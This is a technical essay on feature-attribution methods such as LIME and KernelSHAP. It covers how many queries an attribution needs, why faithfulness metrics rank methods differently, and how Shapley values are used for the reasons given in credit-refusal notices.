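The coefficient φᵢ is the attribution of segment i, and the whole formula is called a surrogate because it stands in for the classifier near this one input.

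LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gives more weight to queries that resemble the original input. It selects a fixed number of segments with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to 0 by penalizing their absolute values, and then refits the coefficients of the selected segments by least squares.

KernelSHAP differs mainly in the weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose them so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the output when the segment becomes visible, taken over all orders in which the segments could appear. The weight of a mask with s visible segments is

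(d − 1) / [C(d,s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d,s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from d. With four segments, masks that show one or three have a weight of 0.25, and masks that show two have a weight of 0.125. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so the surrogate has to match the classifier exactly on both. The result is exact only if the regression includes all 2^d masks. For 50 segments that is about 10¹⁵ queries, so KernelSHAP uses a sample.

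### Why repeated runs disagree

Suppose the output for three segments is exactly 0.1 + 0.6z₁ + 0.2z₃, so the second segment has no effect. The masks (1,1,1), (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. Because the first two segments are always kept or masked together, the regression can determine that their combined effect is 0.6, but not how much each contributes. A fourth query with (1,0,0) gives 0.7, which shows that the first segment contributes all of it.

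For an additive classifier like this, d + 1 suitable masks determine all the coefficients. Real classifiers respond to combinations of segments, so the best fit depends on which masks the sample contains. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 queries each time. Only three features appeared consistently among the top five, and their order varied.

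In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) found that nearly all the error in KernelSHAP's attributions for an income prediction came from randomly sampling the masks. The variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. Pairing each mask with its complement, which shows only the segments the first mask hides, reduced the variance further.

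Neither method specifies how many queries to run. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) estimate the number from a small initial sample. If each segment is visible half the time and all queries have equal weight, the variance of a coefficient with T queries is about 4s²/T, where s² is the average squared difference between the surrogate and the classifier. With s² = 0.05, a 95% margin of ±0.05 requires 4 × 0.05 / (0.05/1.96)², or about 308 queries.

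An attribution can be unreliable even with many queries. Tan, Tian and Li (*GLIME*, 2023) compared two LIME runs with 16,384 queries each, and the overlap between the explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to how LIME weights its queries. At LIME's default setting for images, each hidden segment multiplies a query's weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about one ten-millionth. If an image has 20 segments, a random mask usually hides about ten, which gives the query a weight near 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one mask in 50,000 hides at most one segment, so 16,384 queries may not include any. The regression then has almost no usable data, and its penalty on large coefficients pulls the attributions towards 0.

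### The query channel

These studies concern particular regression methods. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask how many queries any method would need, however much computation it used. They treat the explanation, which is the set S of the k segments with nonzero coefficients, as a message sent over a noisy channel. Each query is one use of the channel, and the decoder is the program that infers S from the masks and outputs.

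If all sets of k segments are equally likely, identifying the right one takes

H(S) = log₂ C(d,k) bits.

To find out how much one query can provide, Karakaya and Ercetin assume that the output is

Y = z·Φ + ε

where Φ is the list of true coefficients, z·Φ is the sum of the visible ones, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The capacity C is the largest mutual information I(Φ;Y|Z) that any way of choosing masks can achieve. For a given mask, the information is at most

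½ log₂(1 + Var(z·Φ)/σ²)

with the variance taken over the possible explanations. When this variance equals the noise variance, a query provides at most 0.5 bits.

The explanation rate is R = H(S)/T, the number of bits each query must supply. If R is greater than C, the probability of choosing a wrong set is at least 1 − e^(−AT) for some positive constant A, so it tends to 1 as T grows (the converse theorem). If R is less than C, the error probability of the best decoder tends to 0 (the achievability theorem). This decoder, maximum likelihood, fits the coefficients separately for every possible set of k segments and keeps the set with the smallest squared error.

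Choosing 5 of 50 segments means choosing one of 2,118,760 sets, which takes 21.015 bits. At 0.5 bits per query, that is 42.03 queries, so a perfectly reliable method needs at least 43. A dense explanation specifies all 50 coefficients. If each coefficient can take 16 distinguishable values, the explanation contains 50 × 4 = 200 bits and requires at least 400 queries.

Both theorems describe a limit in which the number of possible sets grows along with T, so they do not imply that an explanation of one 50-segment image with 42 queries is almost certain to be wrong. Fano's inequality gives a usable bound for small numbers. With 20 queries, which provide at most 10 bits, the chance of finding the right set is at most (10 + 1)/21.015, or about 52%.

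The achievability theorem is also too optimistic, because I(Φ;Y|Z) includes information about the *size* of the coefficients. Suppose exactly one of eight segments matters, its coefficient has a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. Identifying the segment takes 3 bits. A query that shows four segments provides about 6 bits, so the theorem's condition holds for a single query. But only about 1 of those bits concerns which segment matters, since the output is either close to 0 or clearly different, and the other 5 describe the coefficient's size. One query therefore leaves about four candidates, and finding the segment takes three queries.

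More generally, T masks produce at most 2^T patterns of "visible" and "hidden" for a segment, so T queries cannot distinguish more than 2^T segments, however low the noise. The converse does not have this problem, because overcounting information only weakens a lower bound. Its proof does require masks that do not depend on the unknown message, and the random masks of LIME and KernelSHAP meet this condition.

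### What finer segmentation costs

Smaller segments would show more precisely which part of a picture matters, but they create more possible explanations. Karakaya and Ercetin define the critical resolution as the largest number of segments d for which H(S), the entropy of the explanation, is at most TC, the number of queries times the bits per query. With 50 queries at 0.5 bits each, the total is 25 bits. If the explanation consists of k = 5 segments, the critical resolution is then 85 segments.

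This calculation keeps k fixed, as if five segments could still cover an object after each segment was cut in half. If the relevant area stays the same, k grows in proportion to d, and the number of queries needed rises much faster.

| Segments | Relevant segments | Bits | Minimum queries at 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 21.0 | 43 |
| 100 | 5 | 26.2 | 53 |
| 200 | 5 | 31.2 | 63 |
| 100 | 10 | 44.0 | 88 |
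| 200 | 20 | 90.4 | 181 |

Karakaya and Ercetin also assume that the information from T queries stays roughly constant as d grows, which is doubtful when finer segmentation divides the same object. A random mask either shows or hides an object that is a single segment, but if the object consists of 100 segments, nearly every mask shows about half of it, so the outputs hardly differ. If a total effect of 1 is spread evenly over k segments, the variance of the visible part is about 1/(4k). With a noise variance of 0.05, the limit per query falls from 0.5 bits at k = 5 to 0.29 bits at k = 10, and the minimum number of queries for 10 of 100 segments rises from 88 to 151.

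The main demonstration uses a photograph of an astronaut. Instead of a trained classifier, a simple program sums the brightness of the visible part of the face and adds Gaussian noise. With 800 queries, rating about 60 segments was enough to locate the face, but rating about 10,000 pixels individually failed. With 300 queries, the correlation between the recovered and true maps was high for small d, dropped rapidly as d passed about 150, and collapsed near 300.

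These results show that segmentation matters, but the collapse near d = T has a simpler cause than channel capacity. The decoder was ridge regression, which estimates all d coefficients without assuming that most are 0, and 300 outputs cannot determine more than 300 independent coefficients. A decoder that looks for a small set might still succeed with 600 segments. If the face covered 5% of the picture, finding its 30 segments would take about 168 bits, or 0.56 bits per query. A second experiment, with the Lasso, supports the theory more directly, because the correlation fell at about the point where H(S) exceeded the estimated information. But the theorem concerns exact recovery, and a map can correlate well with the truth while including several wrong segments.

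### Three decoders on the same queries

To compare practical methods with the theoretical limit, Karakaya and Ercetin simulated explanations with 2 relevant segments out of 12. There are only 66 possible pairs, so the maximum-likelihood decoder can try them all. The coefficients came from a standard normal distribution, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1.

The maximum-likelihood decoder went abruptly from failing to succeeding near the number of queries at which the estimated information reached H(S), here 6.04 bits. The Lasso needed more queries, and ordinary least squares needed the most. Karakaya and Ercetin call the difference between the decoder and the Lasso the algorithmic gap. In this gap, the queries contain enough information, but the Lasso does not extract it. Trying every set is rarely practical, since choosing 5 of 50 segments would require over two million regressions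 for one explanation.

They also mark k log(d/k) queries as the lower bound, which is about 5 with base-2 logarithms. This formula leaves out the capacity, so it is correct only at 1 bit per query. With these settings, a query can provide up to ½ log₂(1 + 2/0.01) = 3.8 bits, so the bound is only 2 queries. No decoder could succeed reliably with 2 queries, because many pairs of segments would fit both outputs perfectly. The bound is so low because it again counts information about the size of the coefficients.

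This comparison uses the Lasso to represent LIME and least squares to represent KernelSHAP, but leaves out the weights that LIME and KernelSHAP use. LIME's default weights could make its real gap much larger, as the experiment by Tan and colleagues suggests. KernelSHAP might do better than least squares, since Covert and Lee note that its standard software also allows a Lasso penalty. All three decoders are also given k = 2, which a user would not know for a real classifier.

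### Noise, curvature and the linear assumption

Another set of simulations used fewer queries than segments and compared ridge regression with the Lasso. As the noise decreased, the error rate of both fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and the Lasso reached low error at a higher noise level. Karakaya and Ercetin then removed the noise and added curvature, a term that depends on which segments are visible *together*:

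Y = z·Φ + α zᵀQz

Q is a fixed table of interactions between segments, and α sets their strength. When α was small, the Lasso did better than ridge regression. As α increased, both methods reached a level below which their error rate did not fall.

The floor shows the limits of linear decoders. Karakaya and Ercetin interpret it as a lack of information in the queries, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The outputs contain no noise, so a decoder given Q could subtract the curvature exactly and solve the original linear problem. A decoder without Q could estimate it, but would need more queries because 50 segments form 1,225 pairs.

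An ordinary classifier gives the same output every time it receives the same masked image, so apart from small numerical effects, the "noise" in the channel is entirely misfit, the difference between the classifier and the linear surrogate. Karakaya and Ercetin treat misfit as Gaussian noise and describe this as a worst case that gives a *lower* bound on capacity. However, proving a minimum number of queries requires an upper bound on capacity. If the true capacity is 1 bit per query instead of 0.5, identifying 5 of 50 segments requires at least 22 queries, not 43. The minimum of 43 therefore holds for the Gaussian model and is only a rough guide for a real network.

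Some guarantees do not require the classifier to be nearly linear. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) change how KernelSHAP samples its masks and prove that a number of queries proportional to d log d is enough for accurate estimates. Their guarantee concerns approximate Shapley values, whereas in the query channel, any error in the selected set is a complete failure.

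Exact recovery is a strict goal for an explanation that a person will look at. If an answer needs only four of the five segments correct, it is acceptable for 226 of the 2,118,760 possible sets. The task then requires at least 13.2 bits instead of 21.0, so the minimum at 0.5 bits per query falls from 43 queries to 27. *SHAP@k* (2023) likewise aims to find the top k features only approximately and with high probability.

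### A recovered surrogate can still be unfaithful

The query channel models whether a method can find a sparse, nearly linear explanation, assuming one exists. Extra queries cannot make that assumption true. Slack and colleagues prove that with unlimited queries, uncertainty about the coefficients disappears but the surrogate's misfit remains. Stable attributions therefore show only that the regression has enough data. The coefficients also include any missingness bias, which more queries would estimate more precisely but not remove.

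When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged both limits of its surrogate. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a colour found throughout the picture, so no choice of visible segments explains the label. If the classifier is strongly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggested measuring the fit on the masked inputs and reporting it with the explanation. In the LIME example with 16,384 queries, Tan and colleagues found that the surrogate reproduced almost none of the output's variation (R² close to 0).

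Even a perfectly recovered surrogate can be misleading. Suppose an image has two segments, and a classifier outputs 1 when both are visible or both are hidden, and 0 when only one is visible. Revealing a segment raises the output by 1 if the other is visible and lowers it by 1 if the other is hidden. Over the four possible masks, unweighted least squares and KernelSHAP therefore give each segment an attribution of exactly 0, no matter how many queries they use. Yet hiding either segment in the original image changes the output from 1 to 0.

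## Why scores rank attribution methods differently

In the two-segment example, hiding either segment lowers the output from 1 to 0. An explanation that selects only the first segment therefore has a comprehensiveness of 1, the best possible value. Its sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible value, because the first segment alone gives an output of 0.

Attribution methods often disagree, and researchers use scores to settle the disagreements. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If the scores disagree too, the result of a comparison depends partly on which score the researcher chose.

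### Masks without an order

Insertion and deletion curves need a complete ranking of the features, which ShearletX doesn't provide. Its mask separates kept from rejected features without ordering either group, and the features are shearlet coefficients instead of pixels. Kolek and colleagues say both facts make a meaningful comparison with attribution methods difficult, though their supplement includes such a comparison.

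Suppose a mask keeps 2 of 10 coefficients. An insertion test adds these two before the other eight, but the mask doesn't specify the order within either group, so 2 × 40,320 = 80,640 orders are compatible with it. The class probability might rise to 0.9 after the first two, fall to 0.3 as the next few add half of another object, and recover once the image is complete. Four fifths of the curve would depend on coefficients that the mask excluded. If the curve averages 0.6 over the first fifth and between 0.3 and 0.8 over the rest, the area under it can range from 0.36 to 0.76 for the same mask.

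Sorting the coefficients by their mask values, which can lie between 0 and 1, would not solve this. The optimizer raises a value until the gain in class probability no longer exceeds the penalty. If the λ₁ penalty is the only one and the search has converged, all partly visible coefficients have the same marginal effect on the probability, whether their mask value is 0.2 or 0.8.

If we instead ranked the pixels by their brightness in the explanation, a black cat on a white wall would come last, however much the classifier relied on it. Adding pixels in this order would also create the hard borders that ShearletX avoids.

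Turning a ranking into a mask is easy but discards information. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the k highest features, so two attribution methods that rank the same five words highest, but in opposite orders, get the same score at k = 5. A method's score also doesn't improve if its numbers accurately predict the effect of each word.

The unit a score uses to measure size can also change the result. As the half-white row of pixels showed, a pixel method and a wavelet method can produce the same picture and still get very different CP scores.

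### Removing pixels or moving along a direction

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* that ROAR and ROAD depend on the representation in a similar way. They consider a dataset of two images, one per class, and assume that a retrained classifier can tell them apart as long as they differ noticeably in at least one pixel. If the images differ in 100 pixels, ROAR has to remove all 100 before accuracy falls. In a rotated coordinate system whose first axis runs from one image to the other, they differ only in the first coordinate, so removing that coordinate is enough.

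The assumption also means ROAR cannot distinguish some good attributions from bad ones. Suppose the two images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second, and hardly at all in the third. One method gives the attributions (1, 2, 0), which match the differences, and another gives (2, 1, 0). Accuracy falls only when the first two pixels have both been removed, so ROAR gives both methods the same score.

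GOAR treats the attributions v as a direction and moves the image x the opposite way, toward x − v, by increasing distances. This changes all the pixels gradually instead of removing them, and it does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Subtracting v can leave an unnatural pattern in the image, and a retrained classifier can infer the class from that pattern, just as it can from the shape of a mask. GOAR therefore adds a little noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model (a network that turns noise into realistic images step by step) to remove both the noise and the pattern. This step takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10. When Park and colleagues omitted it, every attribution method did worse than random vectors.

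GOAR then trains a new classifier on the moved images, but its accuracy alone would be misleading. Suppose one class is at +1 and the other at −1, and the attributions point in the right direction. Moving each image by 1 puts both classes at 0, where no classifier can distinguish them. Moving each by 2 swaps the classes, and a retrained classifier again classifies every image correctly. GOAR therefore counts the examples that have been misclassified at any distance up to the current one.

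Park and colleagues ran a test on generated data in which each example had 64 numbers, averaging 1 in one class and −1 in the other. They made attributions by mixing the network's gradient, which points from one class to the other, with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR's error count rose fastest for the least noisy attributions, while the ROAR and ROAD curves were the same at every noise level.

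The GOAR paper concludes that the pixel-based tests failed, but all 64 numbers in this dataset are equally informative. With a variance of 0.3, any one of them identifies the class about 97% of the time. The correct attributions are therefore all equal, and adding noise only reorders features that should tie, so a test of rankings should show no difference. GOAR detected that the noise had changed the direction of the attributions, which is a different property from their ranking.

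Park and colleagues also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares attributions with the known features of an interpretable model, such as logistic regression. The table shows how closely the performance loss in each test correlated with one of the benchmark's six measures, the overlap between the highest-ranked features and the correct ones.

| Dataset | GOAR | ROAR | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.97 | −0.75 | −0.48 |
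| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 0.95 | −0.63 | −0.52 |
| Synthetic | 0.66 | −0.87 | −0.24 |

GOAR had the highest correlation in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset and measure. The exception was agreement on attribution signs in the Adult dataset, where EVAL-X reached 0.75 and GOAR reached 0.15.

These results are stronger evidence than the 64-number test, because the negative correlations mean that ROAR tended to rank attributions higher when they were *farther* from the correct ones. But the benchmark may suit GOAR particularly well. The gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its weights, so if the weights count as the correct answer, a plain gradient matches them by construction. GOAR also favours gradients. For f = x₁ + x₂ at the input (0, 3), the gradient is (1, 1), because a small change in either feature has the same effect. Gradient × input, another attribution method,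 gives (0, 3), because the second feature supplies the whole output. Both attributions are correct, but only the gradient is the direction in which f changes fastest.

GOAR consistently ranked plain gradients and SmoothGrad highest on image and tabular datasets, but in the benchmark with randomly deleted patches, adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients made the score much worse. Part of this difference may come from whether a test uses the attributions as a direction or as amounts. Park and colleagues accept pixel removal for ranking individual pixels, although their objection about ties still applies.

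### Controlling how much text remains visible

Two methods can also get different scores because one of them keeps more of the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found this fault in Soft-NS and Soft-NC, two scores that Zhao and Shan proposed for language models in 2024.

The scores are probabilistic versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each word has an attribution between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, this number is the probability that the word stays in the input. Otherwise, the program sets the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. For Soft-NC, the attribution is the probability that the program removes the word. With Δ for the distance between the model's next-word probabilities before and after masking, and Δ₀ for that distance when every word is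 missing,

Soft-NS = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_keep) / Δ₀

Soft-NC = Δ_remove / Δ₀

Higher is better for both scores, but a method can raise its Soft-NS just by giving every word a higher attribution, because more words are then kept. The table shows results for IMDb film reviews. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing measures what happens when the network ignores one word at a time. The first two columns of numbers come from Llama with the original score. The last column gives each method's better and worse rank across Llama and Mistral, another language model, after Huang and Chan equalized the number of words kept.

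| Method | Average words kept | Soft-NS | Places among these eight with equal retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 3 and 5 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 8 and 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 4 and 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 4 and 5 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 | 6 and 7 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 3 and 6 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 1 and 2 |

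The original score ranked random attributions second and Value Zeroing last. It mostly measured how many words each method kept, since its ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.83 with that number.

The corrected scores, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every attribution sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method gives four words the attributions 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second 1.02, although they agree on the order. For a target of π = 0.255, the first method's α is 2 and the second's is 1. Both then have the same attributions and the same score.

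Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. The new ranking therefore also reflects many levels of masking, not just the one each method happened to produce. The transformation can't change an attribution of exactly 0, because 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. If a method gives three of four words an attribution of 0, α can bring the average close to 0.25 but never to 0.5.

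Equal retention corrected the most obvious error in Soft-NS, but random attributions still did well under π-Soft-NC. On SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, they scored highest of all nine methods for one of the two models. The other methods may identify evidence no better than chance does, or zeroing words may change the output for reasons unrelated to evidence.

Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC for both models, but Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many of the network's layers it uses, separately for each dataset and model. For one model, its first place also depends on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while nearly all scores on the other four datasets are below 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average would rank fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

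Huang and Chan also ran a version in which the network keeps the attention weights it calculated for the complete text. Masking then removes a word's contribution without shifting attention to other words. For one model, Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh of nine methods on average π-Soft-NC. It also ranked seventh for both models in an ordinary insertion test. Huang and Chan attribute the insertion result to Grad-ELLM spreading importance over many words, so that small errors easily change their order.

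### Disagreement without measurement error

Suppose a review contains three relevant parts: a = "terrible", b = "not" and c = "recommended". A classifier gives the complete review a score of 1 for "negative", and masking causes no artifacts at all. The other relevant scores are:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| "terrible" (a) | 0.5 |
| "not" (b) | 0.2 |
| "not recommended" (b and c) | 0.9 |
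| "terrible", "recommended" (a and c) | 0.6 |

If an explanation may contain only one word, "terrible" has the better sufficiency score, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 against 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for "not" (lower is better). But "not" has the better comprehensiveness score. Deleting it lowers the model's score by 0.4, while deleting "terrible" lowers it by only 0.1, because "not recommended" remains.

The Shapley value gives a third answer, a tie between a and b. The difference between their Shapley values is the average of two differences in score, a minus b when each is the only visible word (0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3) and a minus b when c is also visible (0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3). That average is zero. The remaining scores, such as that for "recommended" alone, cancel out.

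More queries, better replacements or a larger test set would not change any of these results. "Terrible" is the best single word for reproducing the prediction, but removing "not" would change the prediction most.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if there is some model output for which they put two explanations in opposite orders. The review proves this for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their own proof uses four features and also covers explanation infidelity, which treats attributions as predictions of how much the score s will fall. With φ for the list of attributions and I for a random change to the input, infidelity is the average squared error

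E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

In the proof, the complete input has a score of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
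| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one criterion. The first predicts every single removal perfectly but scores worst on the other two criteria.

A single reversal makes two criteria non-equivalent, even if they agree on every other image, so the proof does not establish how often the problem occurs in benchmarks.

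To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues describe a criterion by three choices, together called a faithfulness specification. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs given to the model. The *assessment* determines which model response counts in the explanation's favour. The *aggregation* combines the assessments into one number. They express eight existing criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

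Comprehensiveness and the area over a MoRF curve both measure the fall in the class score. Comprehensiveness removes a single set of features, while the MoRF curve removes a growing series of sets. PGI, a related criterion, perturbs important features and measures the size of the change in the score, regardless of direction. If hiding a word raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, PGI counts 0.3 in the explanation's favour, while comprehensiveness counts 0.3 against it.

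How a score aggregates its measurements can matter just as much. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and calculates the correlation between the drops in the model's output and the summed attributions. Doubling all the attributions doesn't change this correlation, but doubling the perfect attributions in the table to 24, 6, 4 and 2 raises their infidelity from 0 to 39.5, which is worse than the infidelity of either of the other two explanations.

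Shanklin and colleagues argue that such criteria share one concept of faithfulness, that an explanation should be an accurate claim about the model's behaviour. This concept doesn't specify the claim. A set of words may be presented as sufficient for the prediction or as necessary for it, and attributions may be meant to predict changes or only to rank features. On this view, it makes no sense to ask which criterion is correct until the purpose of the explanation determines the claim.

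The argument is convincing for the eight criteria, but their shared concept is partly a result of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. The framework admits only criteria that depend on a fixed model's scores for the original and altered inputs, so it excludes ROAR, which trains new models. The disagreement between ROAR and ordinary removal is closer to a conflict between two concepts, because it concerns whether "evidence" means what this classifier uses or what the data contain. The framework also leaves some cases open, such as replacing black with grey, which might change the question in one setting and only the way of measuring the same thing in another.

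### Reasons for refusing a loan

The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice. For example, US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so the notice has to be faithful to the model.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the model's score among factors such as credit history and missed payments. The notice names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to a faithfulness criterion that uses KernelSHAP's weights and rates a notice higher if replacing more of its named factors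 goes along with larger improvements in the model's score.

The reference profile affects which reasons appear. Suppose the predicted log-odds of default rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use and fall by 0.2 for each year of credit history. An applicant uses 90% of her credit and has a two-year history.

| Reference profile | Contribution of credit use | Contribution of credit history |
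|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 60% in use, 5 years | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Very favourable: 20% in use, 20 years | 3.5 | 3.6 |

A notice with one reason would name credit use in the first case and credit history in the second. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused this application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. An example in the official guidance also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a more favourable profile.

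Attribution is harder when factors act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use raise the log-odds by 4 only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would remove all 4. If the lender's record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

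Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If the penalty of 4 applies when *either* factor is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing. Neither factor would appear to matter, but the Shapley value would still give each 2. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the threshold but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

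### Unreliable metrics or different questions

Other researchers see the disagreement as a sign that the metrics are unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of how well psychological tests measure what they should. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the results showed that the metrics did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Chan and colleagues later compared metrics by how often they rated faithful explanations above random ones. In 2025, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

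Tomsett and colleagues' result is compatible with both views. Two metrics may fail to measure the same thing because one is mostly noise, or because each accurately measures something different. The second explanation doesn't justify every disagreement, though. Soft-NS ranked random attributions second because they kept the most words, and that ranking makes no sense for any reasonable purpose an explanation might have.

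A metric may also measure the network instead of the attribution method. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to robustness scores, which penalize a method when a small change to the input changes its attributions. In one of the paper's examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images, and noise of at most 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. The attributions should change in these cases because the prediction changed.

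Kiourti and colleagues therefore compare only images that look similar and also have similar logits for the predicted class. This removes one source of error, but a model can produce similar logits for different reasons. For example, changing "terrible" to a neutral word in a review, and a neutral word elsewhere to "awful", might leave the logit unchanged, but a faithful attribution would have to move from "terrible" to "awful".

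Repeating each metric would help separate noise from real differences. A researcher could divide the test images into two random halves, rank the attribution methods on each half, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. This gives the metric's reliability, R. Random error weakens the correlation between two metrics roughly according to a standard formula from psychometrics:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

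Suppose two metrics have an observed correlation of 0.2. If both have a reliability of 0.9, their true correlation is about 0.22, so they measure largely different things. If both have a reliability of 0.3, their true correlation is about 0.67, so much of their disagreement comes from noise.

Testing whether two scores rank attribution methods similarly requires more methods than most studies compare. With eight methods, two unrelated rankings have a correlation above 0.73 or below −0.73 in nearly one comparison out of twenty. Averages over thousands of images can also be stable when the rankings for individual images are not. A stable average is enough for choosing a method, but not for judging a single explanation, such as the reasons given in one applicant's notice.

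A highly reliable metric can still be invalid, because the same bias can recur in every test. On any set of reviews, Soft-NS would probably give higher scores to methods that keep many words. Researchers therefore also need to vary details of the test that should not affect the results. On CIFAR-10, for example, using ROAD's method to replace the removed pixels made the results of the two removal orders agree much better. If the two orders measured unrelated properties, changing the replacement should not have brought their results so close together.

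The most direct evidence would come from models whose correct answers are known under each criterion. Adding noise to a good explanation makes it worse in nearly every sense, so all metrics should detect it, as F-Fidelity's tests require. But in the review with "terrible" and "not", sufficiency and comprehensiveness *should* disagree. A metric meant to measure sufficiency is wrong if it selects "not", even if it then agrees with comprehensiveness. If metrics pass both tests and still rank real attribution methods differently, that would support Shanklin and colleagues' view. Missing the added noise or failing to produce the expected reversal would support the view that the metrics are unreliable.

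Neither test shows which criterion suits a particular purpose, but some purposes allow a direct check. For credit notices, one could correct the named factors in many refused applications, rerun the model, and count how many are approved. Doing this for both Shapley-based notices and notices based on changing one factor at a time would show which better tells applicants what to correct.
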